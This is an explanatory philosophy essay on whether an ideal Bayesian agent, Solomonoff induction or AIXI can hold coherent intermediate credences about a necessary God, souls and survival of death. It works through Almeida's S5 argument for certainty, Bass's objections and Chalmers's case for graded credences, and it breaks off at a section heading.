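# Can an ideal Bayesian agent have coherent credences about God, souls and other metaphysical claims?

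## What an ideal Bayesian agent is and what it is asked to believe

An ideal Bayesian agent is a theoretical reasoner that holds a degree of belief in every proposition it can consider and revises those degrees by the rules of probability. Philosophers use it as a standard for rational belief, and some AI theorists use it as a model of perfect machine intelligence. The usual examples involve coins, ravens and eclipses, but by definition the agent also has a degree of belief that God exists. This is a number between 0 and 1, and it has to be consistent with the agent's other degrees of belief. People who accept the whole Bayesian framework still disagree about whether every consistent number is acceptable and about where the agent would get its number. The same disagreements arise for souls, life after death and creators of the universe.

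### Credence and coherence

Philosophers call the number a credence. A credence of 0 means that the agent is certain the proposition is false, 1 that it is certain the proposition is true, and 0.8 that it is 80% confident. A proposition can be thought of as the set of possibilities in which it is true. Credences are coherent when they obey three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lays out. No credence is below 0. The credence in the full set of possibilities is 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. Exactly one of "God exists" and "God does not exist" must be true, so an agent with credence 0.3 that God exists must have credence 0.7 that God does not exist. Its credence that God exists and answers prayers can be at most 0.3.

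The agent learns by conditionalisation. It drops every possibility that conflicts with the new evidence to 0, then scales up what is left by a common factor until the total is 1 again. Take an invented case. A village holds a rite to ask a rain god for rain, and the agent starts with a credence of 0.2 that the god exists. It expects rain the next day with probability 0.9 if the god exists and 0.3 if not. That gives four possibilities:

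- the god exists and it rains: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- the god exists and it stays dry: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- no god, and it rains: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- no god, and it stays dry: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

When it rains, the agent lowers its credence in the two dry possibilities to 0. Its credences in the two wet ones add up to 0.42, so it divides each by 0.42 to make them add up to 1. Its credence in the god is now 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. The old credence of 0.2 is called the prior, and the new one is called the posterior.

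A metaphysical claim that makes no difference to what anyone observes keeps its prior. If the agent had expected rain equally strongly with and without the god, for example, the rain would have left its credence in the god at 0.2. A prior of 0 also stays at 0 whatever the agent observes, because 0 multiplied by any factor is still 0. A prior of 1 can't change either.

The best-known argument that credences should obey the probability axioms is based on betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. It assumes that an agent with credence *a* in a proposition will pay up to $100 × *a* for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If the proposition is "God exists", the agent buys a ticket on it for $75 and a ticket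 on its negation for $30, spending $105 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out $100, so the agent loses $5 whether or not God exists. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

The argument has known weak points. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down a bet that is favorable by their own credence, and a guaranteed loss of money seems to be a practical reason for a rule about belief rather than an epistemic one. Bets on God add another difficulty, because an agent might sensibly refuse to pay $75 for a ticket that nobody will ever be able to cash, however confident it is.

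In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce published an argument that doesn't depend on bets. A truth counts as 1 and a falsehood as 0, and an agent's credences are scored by how far they lie from those values, for instance by adding up the squared distances. The agent with credences of 0.75 that God exists and 0.30 that God doesn't scores 0.1525 if God exists and 1.0525 if not. An agent with 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, scores 0.15125 and 1.05125. The coherent pair is therefore a little closer to the truth whether or not God exists. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, rely more on a theorem that Cox published in 1946, which derives the standard rules of probability from a few conditions on degrees of plausibility, written as real numbers.

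A coherent agent can still be wrong, or even unreasonable. An agent with a credence of 0.999 in God and an agent with 0.001 can both satisfy every axiom. Coherence does not guarantee ordinary learning from experience either: after seeing a hundred black ravens, a coherent agent may become more or less confident that the next will be black, depending on its prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes a "Bayesian establishment view" on which rationality requires coherence and updating but leaves the prior open. Objective Bayesians also constrain the prior, traditionally by spreading credence evenly over the options when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how the options are divided. If they are "no god" and "at least one god", atheism gets 1/2. If they are "no god", "one god" and "several gods", it gets 1/3. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss the same problem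 with ravens, where splitting "not black" into "white" and "coloured" changes the prior for "black".

Bayesians also dispute how much coherence requires, and two of those disputes bear on God. Some hold that it requires a credence above 0 in every logically consistent proposition. The standard counterexample is an agent whose credence is spread uniformly over all possible biases of a coin. Because a single point has no width, the agent has a credence of 0 that the coin is exactly fair, and this does not seem incoherent. De Finetti and others allow an agent to have no credence at all in some propositions, provided that it could fill the gaps without breaking an axiom. An ideal agent in the sense used here has a credence in every proposition it can consider, but this definition leaves open which propositions those are.

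### Unlimited computation and logical omniscience

The agent is ideal because it has unlimited time and memory and never makes mistakes in reasoning. It is therefore logically omniscient, meaning that it is certain of every logical truth. This follows from the axioms, since a logical truth holds in every possibility and the credences over all the possibilities add up to 1. A mathematician can be 60% confident that an open conjecture has a proof, but an ideal agent would already have found the proof if there were one.

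Unlike an ideal agent, a human can become more confident in a theory by working out what it entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the history of physics. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails a long-known oddity in the orbit of Mercury, and he became more confident in the theory without making any new observation. An ideal agent would have seen the entailment from the start, so its confidence would not have risen. Many people change their minds about God in a similar way, by thinking through an argument. An ideal agent can't do this when logic alone settles whether the argument works.

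Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking, have looked for rules that would let an agent be less than certain of logical truths. Others keep the strong rule, which requires certainty about all of them, and treat it as an ideal to aim at even if no one can meet it yet. The question about God is more interesting under the strong rule, because it then matters a great deal whether unlimited reasoning would settle the question of God's existence.

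### The Solomonoff prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a way to fill the gap that coherence leaves. Encode everything the agent will ever observe as a string of 0s and 1s, and suppose that some computer program is printing that string. The agent does not know which program. So it imagines a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program whatever, and imagines feeding it coin flips as input. The chance of flipping one's way to a particular program of L bits is 2 to the power minus L. The prior for seeing a string *x* is then a sum over all the programs *p* whose output starts with *x*:

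M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum counts each program once, leaving out copies with useless bits added at the end. Here is a toy version in which only three programs exist.

| Program | Length | Prints | Weight | Share at the start | Share after seeing a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1111… | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B | 3 bits | 1010… | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| C | 3 bits | 0000… | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |

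The first bit is a 1, which rules out C. The agent then applies ordinary conditionalisation, dividing the weights of A and B by their sum, 3/8, to get 2/3 and 1/3. A prints a 1 next and B prints a 0, so the agent now expects a 1 with probability 2/3. The full version uses infinitely many programs. Some of them stop printing at some point, so the values of M can sum to less than 1, which makes M a semimeasure and not quite a probability distribution.

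Rathmanner and Hutter derive the greater weight of short programs from indifference. Suppose each of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits gets the same weight, 1/1,024. Program A needs only 2 bits, so the other 8 can be anything, and 256 of the strings amount to program A. Their total weight is 256/1,024, or 1/4. Program B needs 3 bits, so 128 strings amount to it, and its weight is 1/8. The preference for simplicity follows without being assumed, at least once one has agreed to spread the weight evenly over programs for this particular machine.

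They go on to argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction, which is how to reason from what one has observed to what one has not. His prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight, in line with the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts, and gives simpler hypotheses more, in line with Occam's razor. This repairs a fault in older schemes. If an agent spreads its credence evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens, its credence that all ravens are black starts at 0, and no number of black ravens can raise it. Under Solomonoff's prior, that credence starts above 0 and can rise.

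Solomonoff's method can also fairly assess theories that people invent after seeing the data. In principle, these theories were on its list from the beginning, and a theory that fits the data only by including the data in its own description is long, so it starts with a small weight. The epicycles that astronomers added to save an Earth-centred cosmos are an example of a complication that lowers a theory's weight. The method also has strong mathematical results. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states one such result: if a predictor that knows the true computable source makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term that grows with the square root of E.

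Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the prior depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language, and that this choice can dominate the predictions when the observed string is short. Sterkenburg raises more fundamental doubts. Assuming that a computable process produces one's observations is already an assumption about the world. On this analysis, the method is reliable in the long run because it gives every hypothesis in its class some weight, and it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. This criticism matters little when data are plentiful, but it matters more for credences about God, because the data needed to correct a badly chosen prior weight may never arrive.

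Another drawback is that nobody can carry out the method. Computing M(x) requires knowing which programs print *x*, and a program that has run for a million years without printing anything may still print *x* tomorrow. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed that no general procedure can determine this in advance. One can run all the programs and add each one's weight when it prints *x*, so that the total approaches M(x) from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so the estimated prediction can both rise and fall, and one never knows how far off it is.

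Solomonoff wanted a predictor that could learn every computable sequence, but no computable method can do this. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, adapted from an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963. Given any computable method, we can construct a sequence by computing the method's prediction for each bit and writing down the opposite bit (either will do if the method favors neither). A computer can follow this procedure, so the sequence is computable, but the method never learns it.

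### AIXI

The Solomonoff prior is only a tool for prediction. Marcus Hutter turned it into an agent, AIXI, by adding a goal. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. An agent that knows the probabilities of its environment's responses can use decision theory to choose its actions. AIXI does not know these probabilities, so *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* replaces them with a suitably generalised version of Solomonoff's prior.

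AIXI's hypotheses are environments: rules that take in its actions and give the probabilities of what comes back. Each has a weight, which AIXI updates as it goes. The expected reward of a plan is

Σ (weight of the environment) × (total reward the plan can expect there)

with the sum running over all the environments, and AIXI takes the first action of the plan for which this figure is highest. Leike and Hutter keep the totals finite by holding each reward between 0 and 1 and by discounting rewards that lie further off.

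Suppose AIXI has two environments left to consider, with weights 2/3 and 1/3. Pressing a button gives a reward of 0.9 in the likelier environment and nothing in the other, while waiting gives 0.5 in both. Pressing has an expected reward of 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, so AIXI presses. It never has to decide which environment it is in. Each hypothesis affects the choice in proportion to its weight and to the difference in reward between the actions under that hypothesis.

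Like the prior, AIXI cannot be computed, and it is somewhat further from being computable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still described it as limit-computable, meaning that a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, without any sign of when it has done so. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is not limit-computable. One reason is that when two actions seem to be worth almost the same, more computing can narrow the gap forever without revealing whether it is exactly zero. An agent that only has to come within some small margin of the best action avoids this problem, and they prove that such a version of AIXI is limit-computable.

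AIXI has still kept its standing as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, treats "Universal AI", the body of theory that grew up around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum on which human-level machines are an earlier stage. If this is the right picture of perfect intelligence, it is reasonable to ask what a perfectly intelligent agent would believe about God.

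### Sorting the propositions

Metaphysical claims differ in kind, and arguments that work for one often fail for another. One important difference is whether a claim is necessary if true. Classical theists hold that God's existence is metaphysically necessary, meaning that God would have existed however the world had turned out. If they are wrong, such a being is impossible, at least in S5, the standard logic of necessity. So the claim is like a sum in arithmetic, which is either necessarily right or necessarily wrong. Someone who has not done the sum can still be unsure of it. Both answers are epistemically possible for that person, meaning that nothing they know or can work out rules either one out. Most other religious claims are contingent, meaning that they could have been true or false. Zeus might have existed, and so might a programmer who started this universe running on a machine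 in another one.

Conditionalisation can change an agent's credence in a claim only if the claim has observable consequences. If souls moved the body by nudging neurons, brains would occasionally do something that physics does not predict, and a careful enough observer could collect evidence for or against such souls. If a soul instead accompanied the body without ever affecting it, every measurement would come out the same with or without the soul, and the agent's credence in it would stay at its prior value.

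Other claims are about the agent itself, mainly the claim that it will survive death. Other people can watch its body die and get no evidence either way about whether its experience continues. The agent will find out if it survives, but otherwise it will no longer exist to learn the result.

| Proposition | Necessary if true? | Observable consequences? | About the agent itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
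| The God of classical theism exists | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Someone or something created this universe | No | Only if the creator left traces or intervenes | No |
| A finite god exists, powerful but limited | No | Yes, if the god acts in the world | No |
| People have souls that act on their bodies | Usually taken to be contingent | Yes | Partly, if the agent may have one |
| People have souls that do not act on their bodies | Usually taken to be contingent | No | Partly, if the agent may have one |
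| The agent will survive its death | Usually taken to be contingent | Only to the agent, and only if true | Yes |

### Four answers

One view is that the agent must be either certain that the God of classical theism exists or certain that he doesn't. Such a God exists necessarily or is impossible, and a reasoner with no limits would know which, so a credence of 0.3 shows that the reasoner has limits. The argument does not apply to Zeus or the programmer.

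On another view, credences between 0 and 1 in metaphysical claims are coherent. A claim can be necessary if true even though logic can neither prove nor refute it, and an agent that knows all of logic may still lack the information to settle it. A credence of 0.3 reflects that lack of information and violates no axiom of probability.

On a third position, the agent sets the prior for each hypothesis by the length of the shortest program for it. The agent treats "God exists" as a hypothesis about what lies behind its observations, and gives a higher prior to a God who takes fewer bits to specify.

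On the last view, a universal predictor such as AIXI has no credence about God, because it assigns probabilities only to strings of observations and to the programs or environments that produce them. If two metaphysical theories predict exactly the same observations, it cannot distinguish them and so has no separate credence in either.

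## The argument that an ideal agent must be certain about God either way

The argument for certainty starts from the claim that God exists necessarily if he exists at all. Philosophers usually explain necessity in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. Einstein never left the patent office in some possible worlds, but 7 is not an even number in any of them. A proposition is necessary if it is true in every possible world, possible if true in at least one, and impossible if true in none.

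S5 adds that what is possible does not vary from world to world. If Einstein had never left the patent office, it would still have been possible for him to leave. Whatever is possibly necessary is therefore necessary. If a proposition is necessary in even one world, it is true in every world that is possible from there. In S5 those are all the worlds, so the proposition is true in every world, including ours.

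Suppose the God of classical theism exists in at least one possible world. In that world he exists necessarily, because otherwise he would not be this God. By the S5 principle, he then exists in every world. If the supposition is false, he exists in none. "God exists" is therefore either necessary or impossible, but the argument so far does not show which.

### Three credences that have to match

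An ordinary thing can be possible without being actual, like a bridge across the Atlantic. The God of classical theism is different. If he necessarily exists, he exists. If he exists, he possibly exists. And if he possibly exists, then by S5 he necessarily exists. The probability axioms do not let an agent be less confident in a proposition than in something that entails it, so

credence(possibly exists) ≤ credence(necessarily exists) ≤ credence(exists) ≤ credence(possibly exists)

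and the three credences must be equal. The philosopher Michael Almeida, the main defender of the certainty view discussed here, relies on the same principles in an unpublished draft, *On the Incoherence of Agnosticism*.

An agent that breaks the equality is open to a Dutch book. Suppose its credence is 0.8 that God possibly exists and 0.3 that he exists. It will buy a $100 ticket on "God possibly exists" for $80 and sell a $100 ticket on "God exists" for $30. The two tickets win or lose together, so the agent pays out on one whatever it collects on the other and loses $50 either way.

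This makes it risky to assume without argument that God is possible. Leibniz held that people should presume a thing possible until someone proves it impossible, and Adams (1988) considers applying that rule to a necessary God. Kimpton-Nye (2024), in *The Possibility Bias Is Not Justified*, describes a similar norm in philosophy, on which claims of necessity need arguments but claims of possibility need little or no support. An agent that grants God's possibility on this basis has also granted his existence. But the same presumption supports the claim that such a God possibly doesn't exist, which in S5 entails that he is impossible.

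The equality alone does not require the agent to be certain either way, since a credence of 0.3 in all three claims satisfies it. Almeida needs a further step to reach that conclusion.

### From a positive credence to certainty

Almeida (2022), in *Evil is not evidence*, argues that if S5 is right, nothing anyone could observe is more than trivial evidence for or against God. The proposition at issue is that God is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect in every possible world. Call it N. Almeida, in *Evil and evidence*, a 2023 reply to a critic, simplifies the argument to five lines:

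1. N has a probability above 0, given some state of affairs.
2. If N has a probability above 0, N is possible, because impossible propositions have probability 0.
3. If N is possible, N is true, because in S5 whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.
4. If N is true, N is itself a necessary truth, and necessary truths have probability 1 given any state of affairs.
5. So N has probability 1 given any state of affairs.

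An agent that gives N any positive probability must therefore be certain of it. The same reasoning applies to the denial of N, which in S5 is also necessary if true. The agent can't be certain of both, so its credence in N must start at 0 or 1, and no evidence can change it. Almeida first makes this argument about epistemic probability, which measures how strongly the evidence supports N, and then repeats it for credences.

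If Almeida (2022) is right in *Necessity, Theism, and Evidence*, agnosticism is incoherent. William Rowe proposed a probability of 0.5 for God's existence on the evidence that theists and non-theists share, and about 0.33 after adding his evidence from evil. Almeida holds that both figures entail contradictions. In the paper's draft, the only alternative to certainty he allows is assigning God's existence no probability. An ideal agent can't do this if it has a credence in every proposition it can consider.

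Almeida also presents the problem as a puzzle about trees. North America has some 228 billion of them, and their number seems irrelevant to whether God exists. Here, one fact entails another when no possible world has the first without the second. If N is true, it is true in every world, so every fact entails it, including the number of trees. If N is false, every fact entails that it is false. The number of trees therefore entails the truth about God, but so would any other number. Almeida calls this support trivial. On his view, a genocide might be conclusive evidence that God exists, and the end of all suffering might be conclusive evidence that he doesn't, but only someone who already knew whether God exists could tell which conclusion either event supported.

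Almeida accepts in the draft that agnosticism about gods who could have failed to exist is coherent. His examples are the gods of pantheism and a God who has most of the traditional attributes but exists contingently. Some theists may already believe in a God to whom the argument does not apply. Richard Swinburne, in *Could God be a necessary being?*, rejects the strongest account of divine necessity as implausible and tries to defend an intermediate one.

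### The difference between 0.999 and 1

To show why certainty makes evidence irrelevant, Almeida uses a case that doesn't involve modal logic. Treat "God exists" for the moment as an ordinary contingent proposition. Suppose that the probability of observing serious evil is 0.5 if God exists and nearly 1 if he does not. An agent with a prior of 0.6 that observes serious evil then has a posterior of

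(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

Almeida gives about 0.42. For a prior of 0.9 he gives 0.81, but the exact figure is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. These small discrepancies do not affect his point that the same evidence lowers the probability less when the prior is higher.

| Prior | Posterior | Drop | Odds on God before | Odds on God after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 4 |
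| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99 to 1 | 99 to 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Almeida takes the shrinking drop to mean that evil is hardly relevant for someone with a very high prior, which is true of a single observation. But the odds halve in every row except the last, so enough evidence of this kind would change the mind of anyone who isn't certain. Ten independent pieces of it would lower a credence of 0.999 to about 0.49 but would leave a credence of 1 unchanged. An argument that forces an agent from a high credence to 1 therefore has a large effect even when the rise in credence is small.

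### Bass's objections

In *Evil is still evidence*, Robert Bass (2023) accepts S5 and agrees that every fact trivially entails every metaphysically necessary truth. But he objects that Almeida's reasoning would rule out evidence for almost everything. One of his examples is Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. On a view that Saul Kripke made standard, it is necessary that Hesperus is Phosphorus, because a thing could not have been distinct from itself. Yet people discovered that the two are the same by observing both and plotting their paths. If nothing can be evidence for a necessary truth, those observations were not evidence that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

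Another example is Bass's dog, Tilly. Tilly is a dog, so she is possibly a dog, and in S5 she is therefore necessarily possibly a dog. Bass argues that if no evidence can favor this necessary truth over its denial, then no evidence can show that Tilly is a dog, because an animal that is not possibly a dog is not a dog. One can make the same argument about any factual claim.

Bass adds that the argument undermines itself. People come to trust a proof in S5 by rechecking it and asking others to look for mistakes. If such checks can't make it more reasonable to believe a necessary truth, no one has reason to trust the S5 proofs that Almeida uses. This is a problem for human readers of the argument, though not for an ideal agent.

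Bass argues that Almeida has shown only that every fact trivially supports the truth about God. Some facts may also support it in a non-trivial way. His example is the trillionth digit of pi. The postulates of geometry entail what it is, but Bass doesn't know the digit, and he thinks 0.1 is a sensible probability for its being 3. He predicts that bets at this probability would do better in the long run than bets at 0 or 1. *Entailment Is Not Evidence* (2025) similarly argues that even if every claim entails every necessary truth, this entailment is not an evidential relation.

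Hesperus is a better example here than the digit of pi. An ideal agent would calculate the digit, but calculation alone would not reveal that the evening star and the morning star are the same planet.

### Whether the argument stops at necessary beings

Almeida replies that his argument covers only things that exist in every possible world if they exist at all, such as God and numbers, whereas Venus might not have existed. He considers two readings of "Necessarily, Hesperus is Phosphorus". If it means that the identity holds in every possible world, it is false, because the identity does not hold in worlds without Venus. If it means that the identity holds in every world where Hesperus exists, it is true, but the identity still need not be certain whatever the evidence, because it is not certain given that Hesperus does not exist. The argument therefore fails for Hesperus on both readings,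 and there can still be evidence about planets. Bass had already answered a similar point from a reviewer, saying that he did not see what more the identity would need to be necessary if it holds in every world where Hesperus exists.

The claim that Hesperus is *possibly* Phosphorus gives a stronger reason to think the restriction fails. In S5, a claim about what is possible has the same truth value in every world, even in worlds where Venus does not exist. Almeida holds in the draft that all such claims must have probability 0 or 1, and that an agent who gives a proposition positive probability must be certain that it is possible. An astronomer who thinks there is some chance that Hesperus is Phosphorus must then be certain that this is possible. On the standard view, distinct things are necessarily distinct, so if Hesperus and Phosphorus both exist and are possibly identical, they are identical.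 If the astronomer is also certain that both exist, they would have to be certain that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same object before comparing their paths.

Almeida does not discuss Tilly in his reply. Bass's version of that example is not decisive, because an agent could be certain that Tilly is possibly a dog and still weigh the evidence about whether she is one. But many philosophers hold that an animal's species is essential to it, so a coyote could not have been a dog. On that assumption, any existing animal that is possibly a dog is a dog. Someone who sees an animal in the distance and thinks it is probably a dog would then have to be certain that it is, which is absurd. The animal's contingent existence does not block this reasoning.

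### Changing the modal logic

Almeida also considers replacing S5 with S4. In S4, unlike in S5, world B can be possible from the standpoint of world A while A is not possible from the standpoint of B. This allows some facts to support God's existence and others to count against it. But Almeida shows that in S4, if the probability that God does not exist is positive on any evidence, then he does not exist. The probability that God exists on the total evidence is still 0 or 1.

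A weaker logic, which Almeida calls Kσρ, avoids these results. In this logic, if world B is possible from world A, then A is possible from B. But B can be possible from A, and C from B, without C being possible from A. N can then be true without being necessarily true, so an agent can have intermediate credences in N and its denial.

The drawback of Kσρ is that it makes a thing's essential properties accidental. God could lose his essential omnipotence or acquire the nature of a tortoise, and Socrates, though essentially human, might have become essentially an alligator. In Almeida's model of the Socrates case, three worlds form a chain, and in the middle one Socrates is both human and alligator. Almeida offers Kσρ as a genuine solution but expects some readers to find these consequences implausible.

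The change also fails to remove the underlying difficulty. The trillionth digit of pi is the same in every possible world, whether or not we accept S5. If all necessary truths have probability 1, then the correct digit has probability 1 in Kσρ too, and Bass still can't give 3 a probability of 0.1. The problem seems to come from the way Almeida ties probability to necessity.

### Conditioning on a claim and on its denial

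Bass suggests that even when each of two hypotheses would be necessarily true if true at all, evidence can favor one of them by being more probable on that hypothesis than on the other. In his example, never seeing Superman and Clark Kent in the same room is more probable if they are one person than if they are two. He applies the idea to the modal ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the premise that God is possible. Someone could have a flawless version of this argument only if God exists. Bass says that if people examined a version for a century and found no flaw, belief in God would become more reasonable. An ideal agent would have judged the argument's logic at once, although it might still be unsure of a premise.

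Almeida answers by supposing that Superman is a necessary being, so that the five-line argument applies to him. Let S be the fact that nobody sees the two together. Almeida's calculations are:

P(S | same person) = P(S) × P(same | S) / P(same) = P(S) × 1/1 = P(S)

P(S | different people) = P(S) × P(different | S) / P(different) = P(S) × 1/1 = P(S)

Almeida concludes that S is equally probable either way and so is not evidence. But his calculations give probability 1 to both a claim and its denial, and those two probabilities must add up to 1. On the charitable reading, he treats two cases separately, one in which the identity is certain and one in which its denial is certain. In each case, the other hypothesis has probability 0, so the formula for its likelihood becomes 0/0. Almeida notes in a footnote that one of the likelihoods is then undefined. Neither case therefore has two likelihoods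 to compare, so he has not shown that they are equal. Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, mentions an alternative that treats conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. They could then exist even for a hypothesis with probability 0, but Almeida's calculation would not establish their values.

The same gap affects Almeida's claim that God's existence makes no difference to the probability of evil. As Bass points out in a note, the argument does not require an agent certain that God exists and an agent certain that God does not exist to assign evil the same probability. In Almeida's example, they would assign it 0.5 and 1 respectively. A third agent that gave the first a 0.6 chance of being right about God could use this difference to update on the existence of evil, and its credence in God would then be 0.43, as before. Almeida would object that this third agent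 is incoherent, so the dispute returns to whether intermediate credences are allowed.

### Whether a positive credence implies possibility

The most doubtful step is the one from a positive probability to metaphysical possibility. This step is plausible for objective chance, since a coin has no chance of landing in a way it could not land, but it is much less plausible for credences. The axioms require a credence of 1 in the full set of possibilities, but they do not specify which possibilities belong to it. Almeida acknowledges in a footnote that the axioms alone do not rule out positive probabilities both for and against N. The version he gives there assigns probability 1 to *logically* necessary propositions, and N does not seem to be logically necessary even if it is true. According to *Does Atheism Entail a Contradiction?*, philosophers generally think that atheism is at least logically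 possible.

Almeida therefore needs a stronger rule, that a rational agent is certain of every metaphysical necessity. Tang gives an apparent counterexample. Many philosophers hold that water is necessarily H₂O, but people had to discover this empirically, and it seems reasonable to stay open to revising such beliefs. An eighteenth-century chemist who knew every truth of logic would still have had to do the experiments. Easwaran (2014) instead connects a credence of 0 with what is "doxastically impossible" for an agent, meaning false in every possibility that the agent's beliefs leave open. On this account, an agent can have positive credences in both God's existence and his non-existence, even though one of the two is metaphysically impossible.

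An earlier dispute also suggests that the trouble lies with objective probability. Alvin Plantinga argues that people would have little reason to trust their minds if they had evolved in a world without God. He also holds that theism is necessarily true if it is true at all. Wunder argues in *The modality of theism and probabilistic natural theology* (2015) that these positions together appear to imply that theism is necessarily false. This is presumably because Plantinga's argument assigns probabilities on the assumption that there is no God, and if probabilities can be assigned only on possible assumptions, then a world without God is possible. *Response to Wunder* (2018) presents this as a problem for versions of the argument that use objective probability, and proposes a modest revision to avoid it.

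In the draft, Almeida offers a defence based on the agent's beliefs. He says that an agent who gives God's existence a positive probability must believe that its evidence does not entail that there is no God. It must therefore believe that God is possible and, by S5, that God exists. But an agent with a credence of 0.3 in God doesn't believe that God is possible. Since the three credences are equal, its credence that God is possible is also only 0.3. An agent can fail to believe that its evidence rules God out without believing that its evidence leaves him possible.

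Almeida's formal proof has a related fault. It assumes that a proposition has positive probability on the evidence and derives that the proposition is in fact possible. This contradicts his earlier claim in the draft that someone with a mistaken proof might give a positive probability to a mathematical falsehood, even though such a falsehood is impossible.

Almeida's conclusion would hold for an agent that knew every metaphysical truth, because it would know whether God exists. Logical omniscience does not give an agent that knowledge unless logic alone settles the matter. Bass compares the question to a coin that has landed but is hidden. The result is certain in the sense that it is settled, but someone who can't see the coin may still reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in each side.

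## The case for graded credences in propositions that are necessary if true

The dispute with Almeida depends on which possibilities an agent's credences have to cover. If they cover only metaphysically possible worlds, a proposition that is true in all of those worlds must get a credence of 1. Defenders of graded credences include every epistemic possibility, meaning every way the world might be for all the agent can tell, whether or not it could really have been that way. A proposition that is true in every metaphysically possible world can be false in some epistemic possibilities.

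### What credences are credences in

In *Probability and Propositions*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses a literary mystery to argue for graded credences in propositions that are necessary if true. In the 1980s, someone calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote letters to newspapers in northern California. Many people suspected that she was the novelist Thomas Pynchon. In 1998 an English professor, Don Foster, compared the letters with the work of a Beat poet named Tom Hawkins and found striking similarities. In Chalmers's simplified version, Foster starts with a credence of 0.5 that Tinasky is Pynchon and 0.5 that she is Hawkins. The similarities have a probability of 0.99 if Tinasky is Hawkins and 0.01 if not, so Foster's credence that she is Hawkins should rise to 0.99.

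"Tinasky is Hawkins" is necessary if true, for the same reason as "Hesperus is Phosphorus". Chalmers argues against referentialism, the view that a belief about a person has the same content whatever name the believer uses for that person. If referentialism is right, "Tinasky is Hawkins" and "Tinasky is Tinasky" express the same proposition. Foster was always certain that Tinasky is Tinasky, so referentialism implies that the letters could not have taught him anything.

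Referentialism can also imply that people learn more than they do. Utterson, the lawyer in *Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, has a credence of 0.1 that Jekyll has schizophrenia, which would rise to 0.9 if he learned that Jekyll had a certain trait. He then sees that Hyde has the trait. Since Jekyll is Hyde, a referentialist has to say that Utterson has learned that Jekyll has it and should raise his credence to 0.9. But Utterson has no idea that the two are the same man, so he would be wrong to change his mind about Jekyll.

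A referentialist might reply that Foster and Utterson are not ideal agents, like someone who hasn't noticed that a complicated formula is a logical truth. Chalmers answers that giving both men extraordinary powers of reasoning would not change the case, because Foster would still have to read the letters.

Chalmers also argues that an agent certain of every true identity would be omniscient. Suppose "Fred" names the truth value of the statement "it rained in Athens on the day Socrates died". If it did rain, then Fred is the value True, and necessarily so. An agent that had to be certain of every necessary truth would therefore have to know whether it rained. The same argument works for any statement, so the agent would have to know everything and would have no use for probabilities.

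This is a serious problem for Almeida, even though he limits his argument to necessary beings such as God and numbers. We can let "Fred" name the number 1 if it rained and the number 0 if it didn't. "Fred is 1" is then a claim about numbers alone, so his limit doesn't exclude it.

### A credence of 0.3 in a necessary God

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 in N, the claim that an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect God exists in every possible world. The agent is waiting for the results of a medical trial in which strangers pray for half of the patients. It thinks those patients will do noticeably better with probability 0.2 if N is true and with probability 0.05, by chance, if N is false.

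| | Prayed-for patients do better | No difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| God exists in every world | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| God exists in no world | 0.035 | 0.665 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.095 | 0.905 | 1 |

If the patients do better, the agent's credence in N rises to 0.06 / 0.095, or about 0.63. If there is no difference, it falls to 0.24 / 0.905, or about 0.27. The four credences are non-negative and add up to 1, and each total is the sum of its cells, so the agent has broken no axiom. Conditionalisation works as it would for a contingent claim.

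The agent can also accept S5. God exists in all possible worlds in the top row and in none in the bottom row, and the agent is unsure which row is right. Its credences that God possibly exists, that he exists and that he necessarily exists are all 0.3, as S5 requires.

The agent will pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if N is true. If there is no God, it loses the $30 in every possible world, which an opponent could call a guaranteed loss. But by this standard Foster was also irrational, because a $50 ticket on "Tinasky is Pynchon" loses in every possible world too. The agent in the original Dutch book, which pays $105 for tickets that will return $100, can foresee its loss from its bets alone, whereas the agent with the $30 ticket would have to work out that God does not exist.

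### Whether there are enough possible worlds

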